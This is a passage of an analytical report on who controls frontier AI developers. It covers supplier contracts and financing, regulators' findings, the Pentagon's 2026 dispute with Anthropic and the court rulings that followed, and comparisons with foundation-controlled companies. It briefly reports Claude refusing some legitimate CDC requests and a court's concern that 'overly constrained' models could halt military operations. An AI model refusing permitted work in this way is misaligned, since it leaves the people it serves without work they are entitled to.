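The licence's 2032 end date is unambiguous, but it takes no account of the technology. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will keep its licence for about four more years, and the nonprofit will have no contractual right to take the technology back. In October, OpenAI said that the licence covered post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails", but it did not explain who would decide what was appropriate.

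Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resells. OpenAI's position had also improved, since by then it had Amazon as another source of computing power and money.

### Anthropic's suppliers, lenders and shareholders

Anthropic buys from more suppliers than OpenAI did in its early years, but many of them also finance it. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). In late 2025 Microsoft had similarly committed $5 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported, and in November of that year Anthropic signed a contract to spend many times that amount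 on Microsoft's cloud.

Seven companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at Anthropic's listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic (2026)). Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each. The table shows the main flows of money and what the suppliers could withhold.

| Supplier | Anthropic's payments | Financing for Anthropic in 2026 | What the supplier could withhold |
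|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $20 billion invested; up to $10 billion more | Cloud capacity, its own AI chips, further financing |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | $5 billion invested; up to $15 billion more | Cloud capacity, sales of Claude through its cloud, further financing |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion by June 2033 | $1 billion invested at the listing | Cloud capacity, sales of Claude through its cloud |
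| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion in rent over five years | $1 billion invested; up to $42 billion in credit for the rent | Leased chips, credit |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | None at the listing | Computing capacity, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums for Google and Amazon, and *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives Microsoft's. Anthropic owes all three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft does not deliver.

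Some of the financing depends on how fast Anthropic grows. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Google can defer part of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and that Amazon releases its money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If the board delayed a model for safety reasons, Anthropic could therefore lose access to financing as well as sales. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the revenue targets, but it has kept the figures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how long it could delay a model before missing one.

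Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of interest-free Anthropic notes, which convert into about 1.84 billion shares worth $152.8 billion at the offer price. A 12% ownership cap prevented most of the notes from converting at the listing. (Amazon holds 14.6% of the outstanding shares, so the cap presumably uses a wider count of shares.) If any notes are unconverted when they fall due, Amazon can recover the loan by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. Those payments could be large, since Amazon says more than 100,000 organisations use Claude through its cloud.

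Broadcom designs chips with Google and leases them to Anthropic. It will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent, none of it in cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports an interest rate of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic borrows during a period of breach. Interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

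Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's double role as its lender and chip supplier creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing power (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Some defaults would make much of the rent due at once, and Anthropic could then use only a limited part of the credit to pay it.

Broadcom also has a contingent right of the kind that Aghion and Bolton described. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a separate deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Similarly, Google can pay missed rent and take over Fluidstack's lease at one of the data centres that the cloud company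 rents for Anthropic's use. Because a court can easily establish whether somebody has paid the rent, these suppliers can rely on their rights much more than OpenAI's nonprofit could rely on the AGI clause.

### What regulators have found

Competition authorities have examined these partnerships because a contract can give one company influence over another without a takeover. Under British merger law, a move from "material influence" over a company's policy to actual control of that policy may count as a merger. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. Without a change in the level of control, the CMA had no merger to investigate, so it did not decide whether the partnership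 harmed competition.

The CMA had already looked at Anthropic's ties to its two largest outside shareholders. In September 2024 it cleared Amazon's partnership because Anthropic's British business was too small to qualify for review, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence. In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Both decisions came before the much larger contracts of 2026, so they are weak evidence of the influence Google and Amazon have now.

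In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using information the agency had legally required the companies to provide. They found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and rights to revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions and to demand exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, reduce other companies' access to computing power and talent, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business.

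Neither authority was looking for threats to safety. If a supplier pressed a developer to release a model sooner, a competition authority might well regard the result as healthy competition.

### Can a board overrule its suppliers?

Some critics argue that dependence on suppliers of computing power makes formal governance irrelevant, because no board can risk upsetting the companies that run its models. The best evidence for this is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board faced Microsoft, which could withhold computing power and had offered jobs to the whole staff. OpenAI had no comparable alternative supplier at the time.

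Anthropic's contracts discourage it from pausing, because a company that must pay for its computers whether or not it uses them saves almost nothing by doing so. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, which is slightly less than the year's commitments.

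But Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing. Without any revenue, that money would cover three and a half years of commitments at the same level, excluding wages and other costs. The commitments may grow, and a long pause could trigger some of the conditions in its financing agreements, but Anthropic could still delay a model for several months without running out of money. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 despite its commitment to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, though both pauses were short.

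The suppliers also depend on the developers. The Decoder cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2 trillion in future business promised to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Amazon's shares and notes in Anthropic were worth about $289 billion at the offer price, more than twice the minimum Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud. Cutting Anthropic off would cost Amazon far more than Anthropic's business, because it would also reduce the value of this stake. The stake also gives Amazon a reason to want Anthropic to grow fast, but Amazon has no vote it could use to demand this.

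Both developers have used this mutual dependence to widen their choice of suppliers. OpenAI has negotiated an end to exclusivity, and Anthropic sells Claude on all three of the largest clouds. However, Anthropic's suppliers are not all independent of one another. Google helps design the chips that Broadcom leases out, and it guarantees rents at the data centres that Fluidstack is taking on. Anthropic also expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on capacity using Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. A dispute with Google could therefore affect several contracts at once.

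Zinner cautions that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Outsiders might not hear about it if one did. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined eighteen ties between Anthropic and its partners. Only four appear by name in both sides' filings, and the companies have blacked out large parts of the contracts they published.

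On the evidence so far, suppliers can make a long halt very expensive, but they cannot order a developer to release a particular model. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the most exposed, because SpaceX develops a rival to Claude and bought no shares at the listing. Once the initial terms end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX would give up about $3.1 billion a month by cancelling, and Musk could make that decision alone.

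## State power over a private developer: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can withhold only what it sells, but a government can buy from an AI developer, regulate it and penalise other companies for dealing with it. In 2026 the US government used all three powers on Anthropic within a few months, although it owned no shares in the company.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations,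 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

### How the talks collapsed

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

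Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

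Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

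More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that it would lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin limited the damage by suspending the measures on 26 March. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, according to company statements collected in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The company still says the designation cost it billions, but its other business grew by much more.

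### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| Measure | Effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
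| Designation under section 3252 of the defence code | Excludes Anthropic from work on national security systems | Struck down by Lin |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Excludes Anthropic from military contracts | Upheld on appeal; request for rehearing pending |

Lin ruled on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's whole justification was Michael's four-page memo, which he wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, the government stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that Anthropic might hide harmful changes in a future version. But it conceded that Claude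 was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

That left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition and that no law allowed Hegseth to impose the contractor ban. She rejected only one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

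The Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling. AllMind found no notice of appeal by 3 September. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the other designation.

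The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

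It is more reasonable to worry that the model itself will refuse a task than that Anthropic will sabotage it. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that version was not tailored to government work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Any model trained to refuse harmful requests carries some risk of this kind, so the risk does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

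On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

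### Who decides how the military uses a model

The dispute was about residual control in Grossman and Hart's sense. An "all lawful uses" clause lets the Pentagon decide on any use the law permits. Anthropic was willing to grant nearly all of that discretion but wanted to keep the right to refuse two specific uses.

The government's best argument is that Amodei is not accountable to voters, who can remove a president who misuses the armed forces. A commander also needs to know before an operation that a supplier will not object halfway through. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty.

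Anthropic replied that it knew what its models could do reliably, and that they were not reliable enough to kill without human oversight. On surveillance, it argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because Congress had written the existing law before AI made it possible to analyse information about Americans on such a scale. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

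That offer addresses much of the government's case. A buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere, and Hegseth had said that many other vendors were available. The March injunction left the Pentagon free to replace Claude (Lin, 2026). The issue is harder if every capable developer insists on the same limits, because the Pentagon would then have no alternative supplier and a few companies would in effect be setting military policy. Hegseth's statement about other vendors suggests that this was not the case in 2026.

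### What Anthropic's ownership structure contributed

Anthropic's PBC status allowed its directors to put the public interest ahead of revenue from the Pentagon, but they probably did not need it for the original refusal. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue that February. The directors of an ordinary company could have turned that down to protect its reputation or keep its staff. PBC status became more useful once the government threatened business worth billions, because it gave the board a clearer legal defence against shareholders who wanted it to give in.

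The law permitted Anthropic to refuse but did not require it to, and Amodei plainly wanted to refuse. He had argued in a January essay for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he conducted the negotiations himself. Anthropic told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". No public account reports a board vote on the refusal or any advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

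The structure may have helped by keeping others from interfering. Amazon and Google could not vote to replace the directors, and there is no sign that other shareholders tried to use their power to override the Trust. But the same structure was in place when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause dangerous work that month. It left the company's leaders room for both decisions, so their priorities explain the refusal better than the Trust does.

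No voting structure would have protected Anthropic from the government's next intervention. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer until the government lifted the controls 18 days later. The Pentagon had spent months trying to change Anthropic's contract terms, whereas this order immediately took two of the company's main products off the market.

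### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said it included OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. If Altman's description is right, the companies wanted similar limits but disagreed about what wording would secure them.

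In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute part of the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses to the Pentagon to corporate structure. They argue that Anthropic exists mainly to pursue its mission through its business, so a contract that conflicts with the mission is hard to justify. OpenAI now earns money that can fund its Foundation's charitable work, so its directors can present a Pentagon contract as a way to pay for curing diseases.

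The argument is plausible, but OpenAI's charter is evidence against it. The charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety issues, and Anthropic has no equivalent rule. If the limits on military use count as a safety issue, OpenAI had the stricter legal duty and still signed the contract. Eldar and Ørberg could reply that OpenAI's directors can interpret "beneficial AI" broadly enough to include the contract, but that would mean the directors' views matter more than the structure.

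Comparing Anthropic and OpenAI cannot show how much structure mattered, because they also had different chief executives, relations with the administration and contract terms. OpenAI also made its deal after seeing what the government was prepared to do to a company that refused. Any of these differences could explain why the companies acted differently, and the comparison is based on only one decision from each.

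A company without a mission guardian can also turn down military work, as Google did with Project Maven. In 2018 employees objected to the project, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and this contributed to Google's decision not to renew its work on it (Fortune, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. In 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though OpenAI had just signed with the Pentagon.

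### When the state owns shares

A government can also seek influence as a shareholder, either alone or with other states, as governments did jointly in the satellite organisation Intelsat. Chinese state bodies hold small stakes, known as special management shares or "golden shares", in subsidiaries of several technology companies. The US government took a much larger stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but with far weaker rights.

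| Company | State's stake | Board seat | Decisions the stake reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary | 1%, bought in 2021 | One of three directors | Matters before the subsidiary's board, especially content |
| Weibo's main Chinese subsidiary | 1%, bought in 2020 | One director | Some content decisions and future fundraising, with a veto |
| Intel | About 10% | None | Shareholder votes, normally cast as Intel's board recommends |

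ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Weibo runs a large Chinese social network. The state holds its shares in the subsidiaries that are licensed to operate in China, so it has no votes in the parent companies. ByteDance says its state shareholder has no influence outside China. Inside China, the stake lets officials give their views before the subsidiary acts, and the state can withdraw the licences if the company ignores them.

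The US government paid $8.9 billion for 433 million Intel shares, using grants it had already promised or awarded to the company. Intel described the ownership as passive, without a board seat or special rights to information. With limited exceptions, the government must vote with Intel's board, which strengthens the directors against other shareholders. If Intel's holding in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%, the government can also buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each. Intel can still sell the business, but at a market price of $40 a share, the sale would give the government a gain of $4.8 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

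A 1% stake in a Chinese subsidiary can therefore give a state more formal control than 10% of Intel. The American government's real influence over Intel also did not depend on its shares. About two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. He dropped the demand after meeting Tan.

The Pentagon had no Chinese-style share in Anthropic with a veto over the company's terms of use, so it had to act through public orders and give a court its reasons. With such a share, its director on Anthropic's board could have blocked the two prohibitions in a private meeting.

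## Guardians and foundations outside AI: Ben and Jerry's, Novo Nordisk and Hershey

OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled a company with outside investors only since 2019, and Anthropic's Trust is younger. At some companies outside AI, people who cannot keep the profits have had control for much longer. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had mission guardians for 25 years. Foundation ownership at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk goes back to the 1920s, and a charitable trust has controlled the American chocolate maker Hershey since 1918.

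### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for supporting progressive causes. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board. Fried and Reiter explain that nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors who chose their own successors, while Unilever filled the other two. As guardian, the board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Grossman and Hart would call these specific rights. Unilever appointed the chief executive and held the residual rights, meaning every power that the agreement did not give to the board.

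For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says that its objections in 2008 kept open a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, whose closure would have devastated the local economy.

The public break came over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Israeli law barred him from refusing customers because of where they lived, so he could not stop sales in the territories while continuing them in Israel. In July 2021, at the board's insistence, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the territories and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise, which the board had not wanted, to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement".

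Several American states with laws against boycotting Israel sold their Unilever holdings, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently handing over the business in Israel and the territories, along with rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The independent directors sued Unilever within days. The two sides settled that December, so no court decided whether Unilever was entitled to override the directors.

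Under the settlement, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected her choices, and an arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued Unilever again over the settlement and also accused it of blocking the board's public statements.

Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice-cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum then amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. This removed Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two directors appointed by the parent company. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court for permission to challenge the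 changes. If the changes are lawful, the independent directors had kept their seats for 25 years only because Unilever never tried to amend the bylaws in this way.

### Too little or too much

Critics of mission guardians usually worry that pressure from investors, founders and staff will make guardians do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because investors cannot dismiss them and no pay scheme can reward them for serving an open-ended mission well. Guardians may then hurt both investors and their own cause. Fried and Reiter think this happened at OpenAI in November 2023 and at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors tried to end sales but Zinger gained a permanent right to sell.

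Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. In a summary of their paper, they also expect any future company with guardians to copy Anthropic's supermajority termination right.

Their evidence is thin. They find only three companies with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude foundation-controlled companies that have no outside investors, such as the German engineering group Bosch, and companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose owners need profits to pay for their charitable work. The three companies have had guardians for a combined total of about 35 years and have suffered two public breakdowns. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell whether ordinary boards would have done better. Fried discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

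The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that the company lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the week of the announcement, and rising commodity prices were cutting into its expected margins. It also made a failed bid for the consumer-health business of the drug company GSK during the following months.

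State pension funds sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings, according to Gioino. That was less than 1% of the company's value at the time, about $150 billion, and selling shares does not reduce a company's earnings. The dispute clearly cost Unilever money and took up management time, but Fried and Reiter do not separate its effect on the share price from the effects of other factors.

It is also debatable whether the guardians defeated their own purpose. They failed to stop the sales, but Zinger did not get the English trademarks, and the directors won money for causes they supported. Fried and Reiter acknowledge in a footnote that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. They also argue that the board went beyond its mandate, which tied it to the company's historical, nonpartisan mission on matters such as sustainable farming. If so, a more precise mandate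 might have prevented the dispute without making the guardians easier to remove.

Others draw nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that the main danger is an unrestrained parent company, and that parents should owe duties resembling fiduciary duties to benefit corporations they wholly own. Variant warns that a veto is worthless if the company can remove the people who hold it. Magnum's changes to the bylaws make this reading more convincing than it was in 2021, since the directors could start a dispute with their owner but lacked the power to win it.

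A termination right would have been little of a compromise at Ben & Jerry's, because Unilever owned all the shares and could have dismissed the guardians whenever it liked, even with a 99% threshold. Such a right leaves guardians some independence only where many shareholders must agree to use it. Fried and Reiter may still be right about what investors will demand, although it is unclear whether Anthropic's termination right survived its stock market listing. Some founders may avoid guardians altogether. Gioino notes that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted a guardian structure for the companies they started after leaving OpenAI.

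### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

A charitable foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the listed company that makes the diabetes drug Ozempic. The foundation owns its shares through a holding company, Novo Holdings, whose *Our organisational structure* gives the stake as 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes.

The gap comes from multi-class shares. According to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, each unlisted A share carries 100 votes and each B share carries 10. The foundation owns all the A shares, which were 24.07% of the capital in November 2024. The formula for ten-vote shares gives it

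10 × 0.2407 / (10 × 0.2407 + 0.7593) = 76.0% of the votes

from those shares alone, and its B shares add a little over one percentage point. The foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares. It therefore cannot give up control for a high price, and a hostile bidder cannot win control by buying everyone else's shares.

The foundation can elect directors alone, but it needs other shareholders' support to change the articles of association. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, such a change requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. If every share were represented, the foundation would need the support of about 54% of the capital it does not own. Other shareholders at Meta and SpaceX have no comparable protection against the founder's extra votes.

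The foundation used its control openly in late 2025. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. The board proposed adding some new expertise while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced they would leave. At a special meeting in November, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, to lead the company's board.

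Other shareholders had less than a quarter of the votes and could not have stopped this. Fried and Reiter would not expect them to object strongly, because the foundation depends on Novo Nordisk's dividends to fund medical research and other grants. The foundation and the investors have much closer goals than their counterparts at Ben & Jerry's did. But the foundation's judgment could still be wrong, and a drug company's recovery takes longer than a year to assess.

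The change also removed a layer of supervision. Sørensen still held both posts in March, according to his presentation to a Danish conference on foundations, *Hvordan sikrer erhvervsdrivende fonde vækst, innovation og kapital* (Sørensen, 2026). If the company does badly under its new board, the foundation's chair will have to judge a board that he also leads. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors have a similar conflict.

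### The evidence from Danish foundations

Novo Nordisk is one of many Danish companies owned by industrial foundations, which are nonprofits whose main purpose is to own and preserve a business. These companies employ about 5% of Denmark's workforce, so researchers can compare them statistically with other companies.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) follows 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compares them with about 50,000 others, excluding financial firms and very small companies. The foundation-owned companies were still much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, so most of the comparisons adjust for size, industry and performance. The paper also compares foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family firms.

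| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | 11 points higher; 6 points higher than family firms |
| Top managers leaving per year | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 fewer; 0.03 fewer than family firms |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.01 higher |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% | Not adjusted |

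The result for managers changes direction after adjustment because foundation-owned companies have more managers who could leave. The difference from family firms is weakly significant, and it reverses after a year of losses, when foundation-owned companies lose more managers. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that families find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives. The pattern after losses fits events at Novo Nordisk, where a normally patient owner acted quickly once results got worse.

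The survival figures are the most striking but also the least reliable, because founders usually give a foundation a company that has already survived its riskiest years. Suppose a third of ordinary companies last 20 years and a tenth last 40. If founders donate only companies that have reached 20 years, 30% of them will reach 40 years even if the foundation makes no difference. Thomsen and colleagues accept that this pattern explains part of the gap. After they adjusted for company characteristics, foundation-owned companies had about 36% lower odds than other companies of closing or disappearing in a merger in a given year. The difference between foundation-owned companies and family firms was small enough to be due to chance.

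The evidence on profitability is less clear. Earlier studies by Thomsen and others found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as others on average, or slightly more so, although economists might expect an owner with no personal stake in the profits to tolerate waste. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) cites evidence that large foundation-owned companies do better, but also a 1999 study by Thomsen in which profitability declined over time, perhaps as the founder's influence faded.

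This does not prove that foundations cause the differences. A founder who gives away a company to preserve it may already have run it cautiously, with little debt and loyal managers, and a founder whose company is failing has little to donate. Adjusting for size and industry does not account for these prior differences. A better test would follow similar companies before and after some of their founders set up foundations.

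The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Carlsberg Foundation helped fund the research project, according to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2012), though the researchers say they worked without interference. Some of the publicity claimed more than the later evidence supported. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) quoted Thomsen as saying that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. The 2018 paper reports a threefold difference in the chance of surviving beyond 40 years, before adjusting for how old the companies were when their founders donated them.

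The findings weaken one objection to foundation control, that a company without profit-seeking owners must decay. However, they concern the company's durability, not its effect on outsiders.

### Hershey's abandoned sale

The Hershey Trust funds a boarding school for needy children that Milton Hershey, founder of the Hershey company, set up in 1909. In 2002 the trust owned 31% of the company's common shares and had 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's assets were in Hershey stock, so the school's funding depended heavily on one business. The trustees decided to sell the company and spread the money across other investments.

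The plan became public on 25 July 2002, and Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 that day. Workers and residents of the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, organised protests. The company employed about 6,200 people there, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. The previous December, his office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify, though it had not advocated selling the company. In August he asked the local court that supervises charitable trusts to require its approval for any sale, and then asked it to forbid a sale until it had ruled.

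The court granted a temporary injunction in early September. The trustees appealed, and their lawyer argued that Fisher was exceeding his authority, Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods* reported. Later that month the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and called off the sale. The trust said its reasons were financial and that a rival offer from Nestlé and Cadbury was too low, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*. But a trust official also said, "We had to be very mindful that we were under a temporary injunction." The injunction probably mattered a great deal, since bidders have little reason to raise their offers for a company the owner may not be allowed to sell.

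Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated the cost with an event study, which compares a share's price movement after news with the movement expected from the wider market. News of the sale raised Hershey's value to more than 25% above the expected level, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They calculate that by blocking the sale, the official responsible for protecting the charitable trust cost all shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million lost by the trust itself.

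Klick and Sitkoff's evidence on shareholders' losses is stronger than their conclusion that society lost too. A buyer that planned to close factories might pay more for Hershey, and the share price would then reflect the savings but not the harm to the town. They also mention that a buyer might overpay, and the gain to Hershey's shareholders would then be a loss for the buyer's. The study covers only one company, although Klick and Sitkoff ran extra tests to check that ordinary price swings could not explain the result.

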